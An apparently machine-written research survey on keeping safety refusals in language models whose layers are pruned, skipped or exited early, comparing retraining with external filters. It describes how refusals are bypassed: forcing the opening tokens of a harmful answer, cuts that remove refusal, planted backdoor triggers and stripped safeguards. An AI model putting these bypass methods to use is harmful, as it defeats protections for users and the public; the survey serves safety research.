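# Retraining Shortened AI Models to Keep Refusing Harmful Requests

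## How networks are shortened and how refusal is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most released models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help in making a weapon, and to answer the rest. They usually train and test this behaviour on the complete network. People who run the model afterwards often leave out some of its layers of computation to make it cheaper and faster. The shortened network can keep much of its ability to answer but stop refusing. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found this in models that reuse their layers. Several research groups have therefore tried to train the shortened network to refuse, without adding a separate filter.

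### Layers that add to a running vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (2,048 in Ouro, a model family described in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026)). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). After the last layer, an output head turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

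In symbols, layer ℓ takes in x(ℓ) and passes on

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)),

where f is the layer's own computation. After L layers the output is the original token vector plus L corrections. Every x has the same length, so layer 20 will accept what layer 15 produced, and so will the output head. Nothing crashes. Whether the answer is any good is a separate matter, and Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain when it should be. If the corrections were many and independent, dropping a few would barely change the total. They are not independent, because each layer computes its correction from the sum so far, and a deletion disturbs everything downstream. The damage stays small only where a layer was hardly changing the vector to begin with.

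*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's layers to a line of painters passing along a canvas. Each painter adds some strokes or passes the canvas on unchanged, and if one is removed from the middle, the next can still work with what arrives. Tests on Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, fit this comparison. The model tolerated skipping or even reordering its middle layers, but not its first and last few. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than skipping them, so they are not interchangeable. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. In this early work on older models, shortening appeared to do little harm.

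### Four ways to run fewer layers

Layer pruning permanently deletes whole layers. A 32-layer model cut to 24 layers does about a quarter less layer computation for every token, and its layers take up a quarter less memory.

Early exit keeps all the layers but stops partway and passes the intermediate vector to the output head. Stopping after layer 24 of 32 saves the same quarter of the computation but doesn't save memory, and the operator can change the exit layer later. Some systems fix the exit layer, and others stop once the prediction appears settled. The second approach saves less on newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it could skip for at most a 5% loss of accuracy. They gave the stopping rule an unrealistic advantage by letting it compare each layer's output with the final one.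 On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it could skip 4.69% of the computation for Llama-2-7B and 0.18% for the newer Llama-3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B did best of the six models in that test, at 7.26%. Getting a large saving from early exit on a recent model will probably require retraining it.

Layer skipping is more selective: a token can bypass layer 20 and still go through layers 21 to 32. A small trained component, the router, makes the choice. *LayerRoute* (2026) gives the simplest form of the arithmetic,

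next vector = g · Block(h) + (1 − g) · h,

where h is the incoming vector and the gate g is 1 to run the layer and 0 to pass h through untouched. (LayerRoute sets one gate per layer for a whole input; other systems decide token by token.) The savings can be slight. FlexiDepth, a token-by-token system, places routers in the last 16 of 32 layers, and in *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) it ran 89% of the layers on average over 1,000 responses. It still took 1.94% longer per token than running every layer, because routing itself costs time.

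The fourth way applies only to recurrent-depth, or looped, models, which send the vector through the same block of layers several times, in passes called loops. Ouro-1.4B applies its 24 layers up to four times. By the rule in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), this gives it the computational depth of a 96-layer model but only 24 layers of parameters. Running two loops instead of four halves the computation without changing any weights. Another looped model, Huginn-0125, repeats only a middle block, on average 32 times in training.

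A pruned model has a single fixed shape, so its makers can test refusal before release. But early exit, skipping and loops let one set of weights run at many depths, and the operator may choose a depth at which nobody tested refusal.

### Choosing the layers to remove

Most pruning methods remove the layers that change the running vector least. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this change with a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vector entering a layer and the vector leaving it. A layer whose output has an average similarity of 0.95 with its input therefore scores 0.05. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method runs the model on a calibration set, in this case a collection of books, averages each layer's score over all tokens, and deletes the lowest-scoring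 layers until the model is small enough.

Gromov and colleagues look for a run of neighbouring layers instead. They fix the number n of layers to remove and, for every possible starting layer ℓ, compute the angular distance between the vector entering layer ℓ and the vector entering layer ℓ+n:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity).

A similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10, and a right angle gives 0.5. The method uses the vector of the last token in each text, the only one that depends on the whole text, and averages over many texts. It then deletes the n consecutive layers that begin where this distance is smallest and connects the layers on either side of the gap. Block Influence scores layers one at a time, so it can pick scattered ones. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) applied it to the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it selected layers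 13 to 16 and 24 to 26.

How many layers a model can lose before its score drops depends heavily on the test. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as they removed layers, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing, at 45–55% of layers removed for the Llama-2 family, about 35% for Mistral-7B and about 20% for the Qwen family. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that call for a written solution, any pruning made the largest Llama-2 model worse. Men and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B kept about 92% of its average multiple-choice score after losing a quarter of its layers, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 28.89% to 2.35%. A written solution needs a long run of correct tokens, and one mistake can spoil what follows, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one token from a handful of options. A refusal is also written text, so a good MMLU score is weak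 evidence that a pruned model still refuses harmful requests.

The scores also depend on the text used for calibration. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites recent work by Kim and colleagues, who found that changing the calibration objective substantially changed which layers looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models. A layer may do little when the model processes novels but still matter when someone asks for a bomb recipe.

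### Healing, and training for early exit

After pruning, the first layer past the gap receives vectors unlike those it received in training. Healing is a short fine-tuning run meant to repair this mismatch. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, and the models' ability to predict the next token returned almost to its old level. Models pruned by a simpler rule, which deletes the deepest layers except the last, did badly before healing but about as well afterward as those pruned by the angular-distance rule. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch and adds no new knowledge.

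Healing does not repair all the damage from pruning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and healed them on answers that the unpruned model had written. A Llama model recovered to around 90% of its original score on classification tests but only 63% on tests that require written answers. Fine-tuning every weight on GSM8K's own training problems raised the pruned Llama's score on that test from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Most healing recipes use a single generic body of text, which gives a model little practice in refusing requests. Dhoka and colleagues, who included harmful requests in their healing data, found that pruning reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all four model families.

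Early exit also creates a mismatch at the output head, which in an ordinary model is trained to read only the last layer's vector. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) addresses this during training in two ways. It uses layer dropout, which skips layers at random, and deeper layers more often, so that the model relies on them less. At the paper's usual maximum rate of 0.1, the last layer is skipped one time in ten, a middle layer about one time in 25, and the first layer never. It also adds an early-exit loss, which passes the vectors from intermediate layers through the same output head and penalises wrong next-token predictions, with more weight on later layers. Applying this loss to all layers at every step slowed training and worsened the final layer's predictions, so the method can instead apply it to a rotating subset of layers.

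This training produced a large gain at middle depth, though from a very low base. When Llama-2-7B stopped after layer 16 of 32, its perplexity on Wikipedia (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 1,900 without the training and 8.12 with it, against about 4.3 at full depth. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 0.6% to 11.8%, still far below the full network's 57%. The training can also reduce performance at full depth, as it did for Llama-3-8B, whose MMLU score dropped from 66.5 to 60.5. Elhoushi and colleagues mainly use the early exits to draft tokens quickly and the remaining layers to check them. A model run this way is not really shortened, since the full network still determines every token. The training objective is next-token prediction throughout, so any effect on refusal is incidental.

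### How developers train refusal

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect requests and pair the harmful ones with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers. Training then raises the probability of each token of the paired answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The harmless pairs are essential because a model fine-tuned only on refusals can learn to refuse everything. Supervised fine-tuning is often only the first stage. For example, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, fine-tune on demonstrations and then train on preferences.

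Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing two answers to the same request and marking the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization, which clips each update so that no single batch of answers changes the model much. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, this method trains the language model on its own output, including its mistakes. A variant called Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, so that a detailed answer's helpfulness can less easily make up for its harm.

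Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparison but needs no reward model. It starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference. For a request x and an answer y, let r(y) be the log-probability of y under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference. The loss for a pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(β · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start the two models are identical, both r values are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a refusal by 2 and lowers that of a harmful answer by 2. With β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.51. Wang and colleagues note a weakness for safety work: the ranking does not reveal whether either answer is safe. Both may be harmful, and the loss will still favour the better-ranked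 one.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can carry out any of this training while updating far fewer weights. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition, so that the model uses W + (α/r)·BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and α is a scaling constant. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. In the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, an 896 by 896 query matrix has about 803,000 weights, and a rank-8 addition to it has about 14,000. LayerRoute trains 1.08 million adapter weights across that model's attention matrices, about 0.2% of the model's total. QLoRA, which Gromov and colleagues used for healing, applies LoRA to a model whose original weights are stored at 4-bit precision.

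In their standard form, all of these methods compute the loss from the full network's output. They therefore update the early layers only to help the final layer produce a refusal. No term in the loss measures whether the model would refuse if it stopped after layer 16, or after the second of four loops.

### Counting refusals and harmful answers

The most common safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised or altered to get past a model's refusals, but researchers also use it for plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report the rate for both. Azizi and colleagues call a closely related quantity harmful compliance, and Li and Harris (2026) use the term "unsafe-response rate" in *SafeDepth*.

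A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest, a popular test for over-refusal, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Azizi and colleagues use the refusal gap as a main measure. It is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 15 of 100 harmless ones has a gap of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A model that refuses everything has a gap of 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Two models can also have the same gap but differ in safety and usefulness. Refusing 95% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones gives a gap of 0.45, and so does refusing 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues therefore advise reading the two rates side by side.

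A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving real help. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 87.3% of harmful requests, gave real help with 3.8%, and did neither for about 9%.

Studies can produce thousands of answers, too many to read by hand, so an automated judge labels them. The judge is usually another language model trained for the purpose. Wang and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier, Li and Harris use WildGuard, and Azizi and colleagues use Qwen3Guard together with a check for openings such as "I cannot". Small differences between papers may therefore come from the judge. Dhoka and colleagues use a simpler method, searching the first 300 characters of each answer for any of 27 refusal phrases. Its labels matched hand labels on 92% of 240 responses. An earlier version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which one of the four model families used.

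Shortened models often write badly, which is a problem for judges. When Llama-2-7B was stopped at layer 20 without LayerSkip's training, it produced the word "bridge" over and over. FlexiDepth does far less damage, but its answer to a question about wrapping a present still repeated the steps for cutting and taping the paper.

Such nonsense contains no usable instructions, so a judge may well count it as a refusal. Azizi and colleagues ran an ordinary transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, with half its layers. Their scoring counted it as refusing 93.8% of harmful requests, up from 80.3% for the intact model, but also 98.4% of harmless ones. It solved under 1% of the maths problems. Judged only by how often it refused harmful requests, the damaged model would rank as safer than the intact one. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was −0.046, which shows that it was not refusing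 harmful requests selectively.

The opposite error occurs when a damaged model responds to a harmful request with text that is on topic but useless, and a judge that rates only content labels it harmful help. Azizi and colleagues discard repetitive answers before scoring for this reason. A phrase list is cruder still, since any gibberish without "I cannot" in it counts as compliance. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain single layers ruined a model's maths and code but left its prose largely intact, so a fluent answer to a dangerous question may still be wrong in ways that a judge will not catch.

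## Retraining compared with external filters and patches

A developer can train a shortened model to refuse harmful requests, or leave the model as it is and add a safeguard. A user may see the same refusal either way, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without the safeguard.

### What default refusal means

A model refuses by default if its released weights refuse harmful requests without a second model, a special prompt or any check at run time. This definition allows the ordinary formatting that marks the user's turn, because a chat model works badly without it. A shortened model must meet the same standard with its remaining weights, and it must still answer harmless requests. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, who train refusal into early exits, make this kind of claim when they say their method adds no filters.

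Published refusal rates do not always meet this definition. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. But they ran it with Meta's official system prompt, which stresses safety, so the result reflects both the weights and the prompt.

### Prompts, filters and patches

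A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's request. Adding one takes almost no effort or compute, but it works only if the operator includes it and the model can follow it. A heavily shortened model may be unable to follow it.

An external filter checks the text going into or coming out of the main model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built a well-known example, Llama Guard, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conversations that Meta's own testers had labelled. The filter receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's answer. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated, and the surrounding program decides whether to withhold the answer. During training, the team sometimes deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe".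 The filter therefore learned to apply whatever list it receives, so an operator can change the policy by editing the list.

Newer and larger versions of a filter have not always been more accurate. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for judging requests, which combine missed harms and false alarms into one number. Llama Guard 3-8B scored 68.8 and the later Llama Guard 4-12B scored 65.5, while the 8-billion-parameter RealGuard filter scored 82.8.

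A patch changes the main model without retraining it. One kind, run-time steering, alters the model's internal vectors as it generates text, for example by adding a vector associated with refusal after a chosen layer. The stored weights stay the same, so anyone who loads them without the steering code gets the unsteered model. Another kind edits a few weights, or restores some that pruning removed, and needs no extra code when the model runs.

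An external filter can work as well as a change to the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the two on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with planted backdoors (trigger words that switch on unwanted behaviour). The edit changed the weights along a single direction tied to the trigger word, and the filter simply deleted that word from the prompt. Across six versions of the backdoor, the trigger still worked 10% of the time after the edit and 5% of the time with the filter. The filter did at least as well as the edit in five of the six. The edit does have the advantage of being part of the weights, whereas a filter has to run on every path by which a request can reach the model. But deleting a known word is unusually easy for a filter, and most harmful requests contain no such word.

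| Safeguard | What it changes | What the operator must run besides the model | Can it give default refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The input text | The prompt | No |
| External filter | Nothing in the main model | A second model or program | No |
| Run-time steering | Activations | Code that alters them | Only if it can go into the weights |
| Weight patch | A few weights | Nothing | Yes |
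| Retraining | Many weights, or small added matrices | Nothing, once merged | Yes |

### Three borderline cases

LoRA trains separate matrices, but the developer can add their product to the original weight matrix and release the sum. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original and needs no extra file, so it meets the definition. If the developer ships the LoRA matrices separately, an operator who loads only the base model gets the old behaviour. Merging does not preserve the safety training if an operator removes layers. If the LoRA matrices were added only to layers 25 to 32 and the operator stops after layer 24, the layers changed by the safety training never run.

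A small trained router inside a frozen model is harder to classify. Some researchers train a router to choose which layers to skip without losing refusals, while leaving every original weight unchanged. Unlike a filter, which judges text and blocks it, the router is part of the network, and the network cannot skip layers without it or a replacement. The router and the weights together can therefore refuse by default, but the frozen weights alone are no safer if layers are cut in any other way. Removing a filter reduces computation and makes the system less safe, whereas removing the router makes the model run every layer again, which is slower but restores its original refusals. The danger is that an operator replaces the router with a different skipping rule.

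The last case is a fixed vector v that the operator adds to the running vector after layer ℓ at every step:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)) + v.

Since v never changes, the developer can store it as a constant (a bias) in the layer's final computation, replacing f(x) with f(x) + v. The released weights then add v without any steering code, so this counts as default refusal, although it is still a patch. If the code adds v only when a detector flags the request, the method needs a check at run time, so it doesn't count as default refusal. A stored vector also has no effect if someone deletes layer ℓ or makes the model exit before it.

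### One cut, a range of cuts, or a targeted cut

A claim that refusal "survives shortening" can mean three things, and each requires different training. Let L(θ, c) be the training loss of a model with weights θ after a cut c. This loss penalizes both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The most limited goal is for the model to keep refusing harmful requests after one known cut, c₀. The developer makes the cut, runs safety examples through the remaining network, and minimises L(θ, c₀). This is enough when the developer prunes the model before release and nobody shortens it further. It does not ensure that the model will keep refusing after any other cut.

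A broader promise covers a range of cuts that the deployer can choose from, as with early exits or loops. Training then has to run the model at many depths and minimise the average of L(θ, c) over cuts drawn from that range. Training can easily cover every option in a looped model with four possible loop counts. In a 32-layer model, there are 25 ways to remove eight neighbouring layers, but more than 10 million ways to remove any eight. Training can only sample from the larger set, so a convincing test has to include cuts that training left out. Averages can also mislead, because an average attack success rate of 5% over 20 exit layers could mean 5% at each exit, or 100% at one exit and zero at the rest.

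The most demanding promise is that refusal holds even when someone removes the parts that matter most to it. Here the developer has to minimise the worst case,

max over c in C of L(θ, c),

where C is the set of removals the promise covers. In practice, training has to find the parts on which refusal depends, switch them off, and teach the rest of the network to refuse. It then has to search again, because refusal may now depend on other parts. The promise also needs a limit, such as a maximum share of units removed, since removing enough of them destroys any model.

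This kind of damage can occur without an attacker. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of models that run on local devices, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal often relies on a few specialised attention heads and channels. Pruning tools that rank parts by the size of their weights, or by their contribution to ordinary text prediction, may rank these low and delete them. This mechanism is a proposal, and refusal is probably more concentrated in some models than in others.

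### Shallow in layers and shallow in tokens

Safety researchers also call refusal "shallow" when it depends mostly on the first few words of the answer. This shallowness in tokens is unrelated to shallowness in layers, which means that refusal depends on computation that a cut removes.

Qi and colleagues gave harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and it wrote harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to open a refusal. Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the base model and the safety-trained model gave to each token of harmful answers. The two models differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers forced the safety-trained model to start with the first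 five tokens of a harmful answer, its attack success rate was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%.

Ordinary safety training seldom includes a harmful answer already under way. People don't write examples that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces one during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues therefore built such examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The loss for each was

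loss = −log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer).

Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data also included harmless requests to keep the model helpful. After this training, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with five forced tokens and 4.5% with 40. The model's win rate on a helpfulness test dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the gain.

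Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to a training signal that weakens at later tokens. They first corrected it at run time by comparing the safety-trained model with its base version at each step and lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favoured. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut attack success with four forced tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. It also required two models in memory and extra computation for every token, so they trained a similar penalty into the weights. Across Llama and Qwen models, the trained version reduced attack success by 48% to 98%. The run-time version would make little sense on a device with too little memory for one full model.

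Shallowness in tokens and shallowness in layers both arise because training left out a situation that can occur in use. Fixing one does not fix the other. Qi and colleagues computed their loss on the full network only, and a model trained to open with a refusal at every exit might still comply at every exit once someone supplies the first words of a harmful answer. The two weaknesses may also add up, because if refusal depends on the first token or two, removing layers only has to disturb those tokens to turn a refusal into an answer. Testing plain requests at reduced depth and forced openings at full depth would show which weakness a model has.

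### Why retrain when a filter is available?

The argument for retraining begins with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers generally cannot monitor these models centrally, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states that they cannot control the inputs and outputs either. If retraining builds refusal into the weights, every downloaded copy includes it.

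Mistakes in a model's weights are hard to correct after release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all the copies of a released model. A filter is easier to revise. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) keeps its safety rules in a configuration file so operators can change them without retraining the language model. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) makes the same case for AI agents that operate phone apps, where a new policy requires updating only the filter. But these updates help only where operators install them, and a phone that stays offline can keep an outdated filter for as long as it keeps outdated weights.

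Anyone who runs the model's weights can also leave out the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls disabling a filter "trivial" for a user with access to the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends building safeguards into the model itself, but describes the methods for doing so as early-stage.

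Retraining will not stop a determined person, because users can retrain weights too, and many do. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Someone who shortens a model to save battery power is not trying to make it dangerous, and may never think of installing a filter. Default refusal helps most in cases like this, where shortening the model would otherwise remove the safeguard by accident.

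### What a filter costs on a small device

People usually shorten a model because memory or computing power is scarce, and a filter uses some of both. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) puts a 3-billion-parameter model at about 1.5 to 2 GB at 4-bit precision, on phones that typically have 6 to 12 GB of memory. Removing a quarter of its layers would save at most 375 to 500 MB. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a 440 MB version of the Llama Guard filter for phones, and adding it would use up roughly what the cut had saved.

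Much smaller filters now exist. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with 15 million parameters that ran on three phones. At four bytes per parameter, it would need about 60 MB. When placed in front of seven small language models, it reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. It classified 94% of prompts correctly, but those test sets contained only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a 66-million-parameter filter whose test included 600 harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. This filter blocked more of the harmful prompts than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (77.1% against 73.6%), but also more of the harmless ones (10.3% against 4.8%).

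| Filter | Size | Typical time | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard (Nakka and colleagues) | 15M parameters | 135 ms per prompt | Three phones | Caught 94% of harmful prompts |
| DistilBERT filter (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | 66M parameters | 28 ms per prompt | Two virtual processor cores | Blocked 77.1% of harmful and 10.3% of harmless prompts |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B filter (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | 0.5B parameters | 179 ms per prompt | Two virtual processor cores | Blocked 70.8% of harmful and 3.8% of harmless prompts |
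| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (Fedorov and colleagues) | 440 MB | Up to 2.5 s to the first token | Phone processor | False alarms on 8.4% of safe English examples |
| MobileGrail, 2B version (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.67 GiB of memory in use | 4.7 s per action | Phone chip | Stopped 71.4% of violations and interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks |

The rows come from different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. MobileGrail's task is also harder than the others', because it reads screenshots and judges each action that an agent proposes. The 0.5B filter's blocking rates come from its full-precision version, but its speed comes from a compressed one. For screening plain text, though, memory use is now a weak argument against filters. A stronger argument is that they miss many harmful prompts. In the tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, even the 8-billion-parameter filter let about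 a quarter of them through.

A filter that checks only the request also gives the same result however many layers the main model runs. It therefore covers every exit, every pruned version and even a targeted cut without training at those depths, as long as somebody runs the filter.

The filter may also be a shortened model. Fedorov and colleagues cut theirs from 16 layers to 12, scoring layers with the cosine similarity that Men and colleagues use, and narrowed the remaining layers. They then trained it on safety labels and the outputs of a larger Llama Guard. The cut filter's F1 score in English was 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the uncut 1-billion-parameter version, but in French the score fell from 0.939 to 0.873. Safety training can apparently work for a classifier at one known cut. Refusing is harder because the model must also keep writing useful answers to harmless requests.

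A developer can use both safeguards. Suppose a retrained, shortened model answers 20% of harmful requests and a filter misses 25%. If their failures are independent, 5% of harmful requests get through. If the same disguised requests defeat both, up to 20% could get through. A developer who tests only the combination will not learn how the model behaves when somebody runs it without the filter.

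## Fine-tuning a language model after layers are removed

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pruning it, so the simplest way to keep its refusals is to include safety examples in that fine-tuning. This prepares the model only for that one cut. Dhoka and colleagues tested the approach on four small models. A short fine-tuning run restored refusals when the data included them, but it also restored one model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

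### What the pruned models lost

The four models have 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Dhoka and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, but always kept the first layer. They calculated the scores on 126 of their own healing examples, including some from the safety set, which were closer to real use than the books that Men and colleagues used. They also kept the cuts small enough that the models' remaining abilities could be measured. Removing four of Llama's 16 layers reduced five of the six tested abilities to the level of guessing, so they removed only two. The size of the cut therefore differs between models, and only the order in which abilities fail can be compared.

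The six abilities were writing data in a required JSON format, calling software functions with the right arguments, following checkable instructions, solving GSM8K problems, answering MMLU questions, and refusing harmful requests. The refusal test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept after pruning and before healing. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing.

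| Model | Layers removed (counting from 0) | JSON output | Function calling | Instructions | Maths | Refusal | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12, 13 of 16 | 6% | 0% | 43% | 7% | 75% (39%) | 76% (−5%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16, 24–26 of 28 | 4% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% (37%) | 57% (24%) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6, 20–22 of 24 | 21% | 5% | 33% | 6% | 77% (29%) | 87% (68%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8, 13 of 16 | 49% | 4% | 66% | 2% | 85% (64%) | 72% (9%) |

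All four models lost almost all of their ability to call functions and do maths. Even with only one layer removed, Llama kept just 35% of its maths score, though it kept at least 75% of each of its other scores.

Refusal seems sturdy by comparison, at 75% to 85%. Yet the share of harmful prompts that the models refused fell from 66–97% before pruning to 29–51% after it. The table hides much of this drop because of how the refusal score works:

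score = ½ · (share of harmful prompts refused + share of harmless prompts answered).

This equals ½ · (1 + refusal gap), so a model with no refusal gap scores 0.5. The corrected figure counts only the part above 0.5:

(score after pruning − 0.5) / (score before pruning − 0.5).

Qwen's score fell from 0.73 to about 0.584, which is 80% of the original. But subtracting 0.5 from both scores leaves 0.23 and 0.084, so the corrected figure is 37%. This is also the share of the refusal gap that Qwen kept. Across the four pruned models, that share ranged from 29% to 64%.

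The correction also weakens the evidence that the four models lose their abilities in the same order. Dhoka and colleagues measure this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W drops from 0.92 on raw scores to 0.62 on corrected ones. Function calling and maths remain among the worst-hit abilities in every model. On average, refusal is the second least affected of the six abilities, after instruction following.

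### Maths fails before refusal

Azizi and colleagues found a similar order when they removed layers from two ordinary models, as a comparison for their work on looped models, where refusal fades early. They took out between one and ten of 28 layers and did no healing. They again scored refusals only on coherent (non-repetitive) answers. These are the results for the milder cuts:

| Model | Layers removed | Coherent answers to harmful prompts | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap |
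|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 99.6% | 73.3% | 80.3% | 5.3% | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 98.1% | 63.3% | 78.4% | 5.3% | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 35.0% | 45.8% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 56.8% | 12.5% | 0.443 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 98.5% | 44.5% | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 72.3% | 34.2% | 97.9% | 54.2% | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 44.2% | 14.2% | 96.5% | 57.1% | 0.394 |
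| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 34.6% | 2.5% | 97.8% | 62.5% | 0.353 |

With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 0.894 of its refusal gap but only 0.625 of its maths accuracy, a difference of 0.269 (95% interval 0.075 to 0.468). With one layer removed, the difference was 0.111, and the interval included zero.

The true margin is probably smaller. With two layers removed, the refusal figures come from the 35% of answers that were still coherent, while the maths figure counts all 120 problems, including any that the model answered with nonsense. The gap also held up partly because the model stopped refusing harmless prompts altogether, while its refusal of harmful prompts fell by 13 percentage points. But Dhoka and colleagues did not filter out incoherent answers and also found that maths failed first, so the order looks sound.

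The two studies got different results for shortened versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In both, the intact model refused nearly all harmful prompts and around half of the harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues found that it still refused at least 96% of harmful prompts after every cut that left any coherent answers. In the other study, it refused at most 51% of harmful prompts with seven layers removed.

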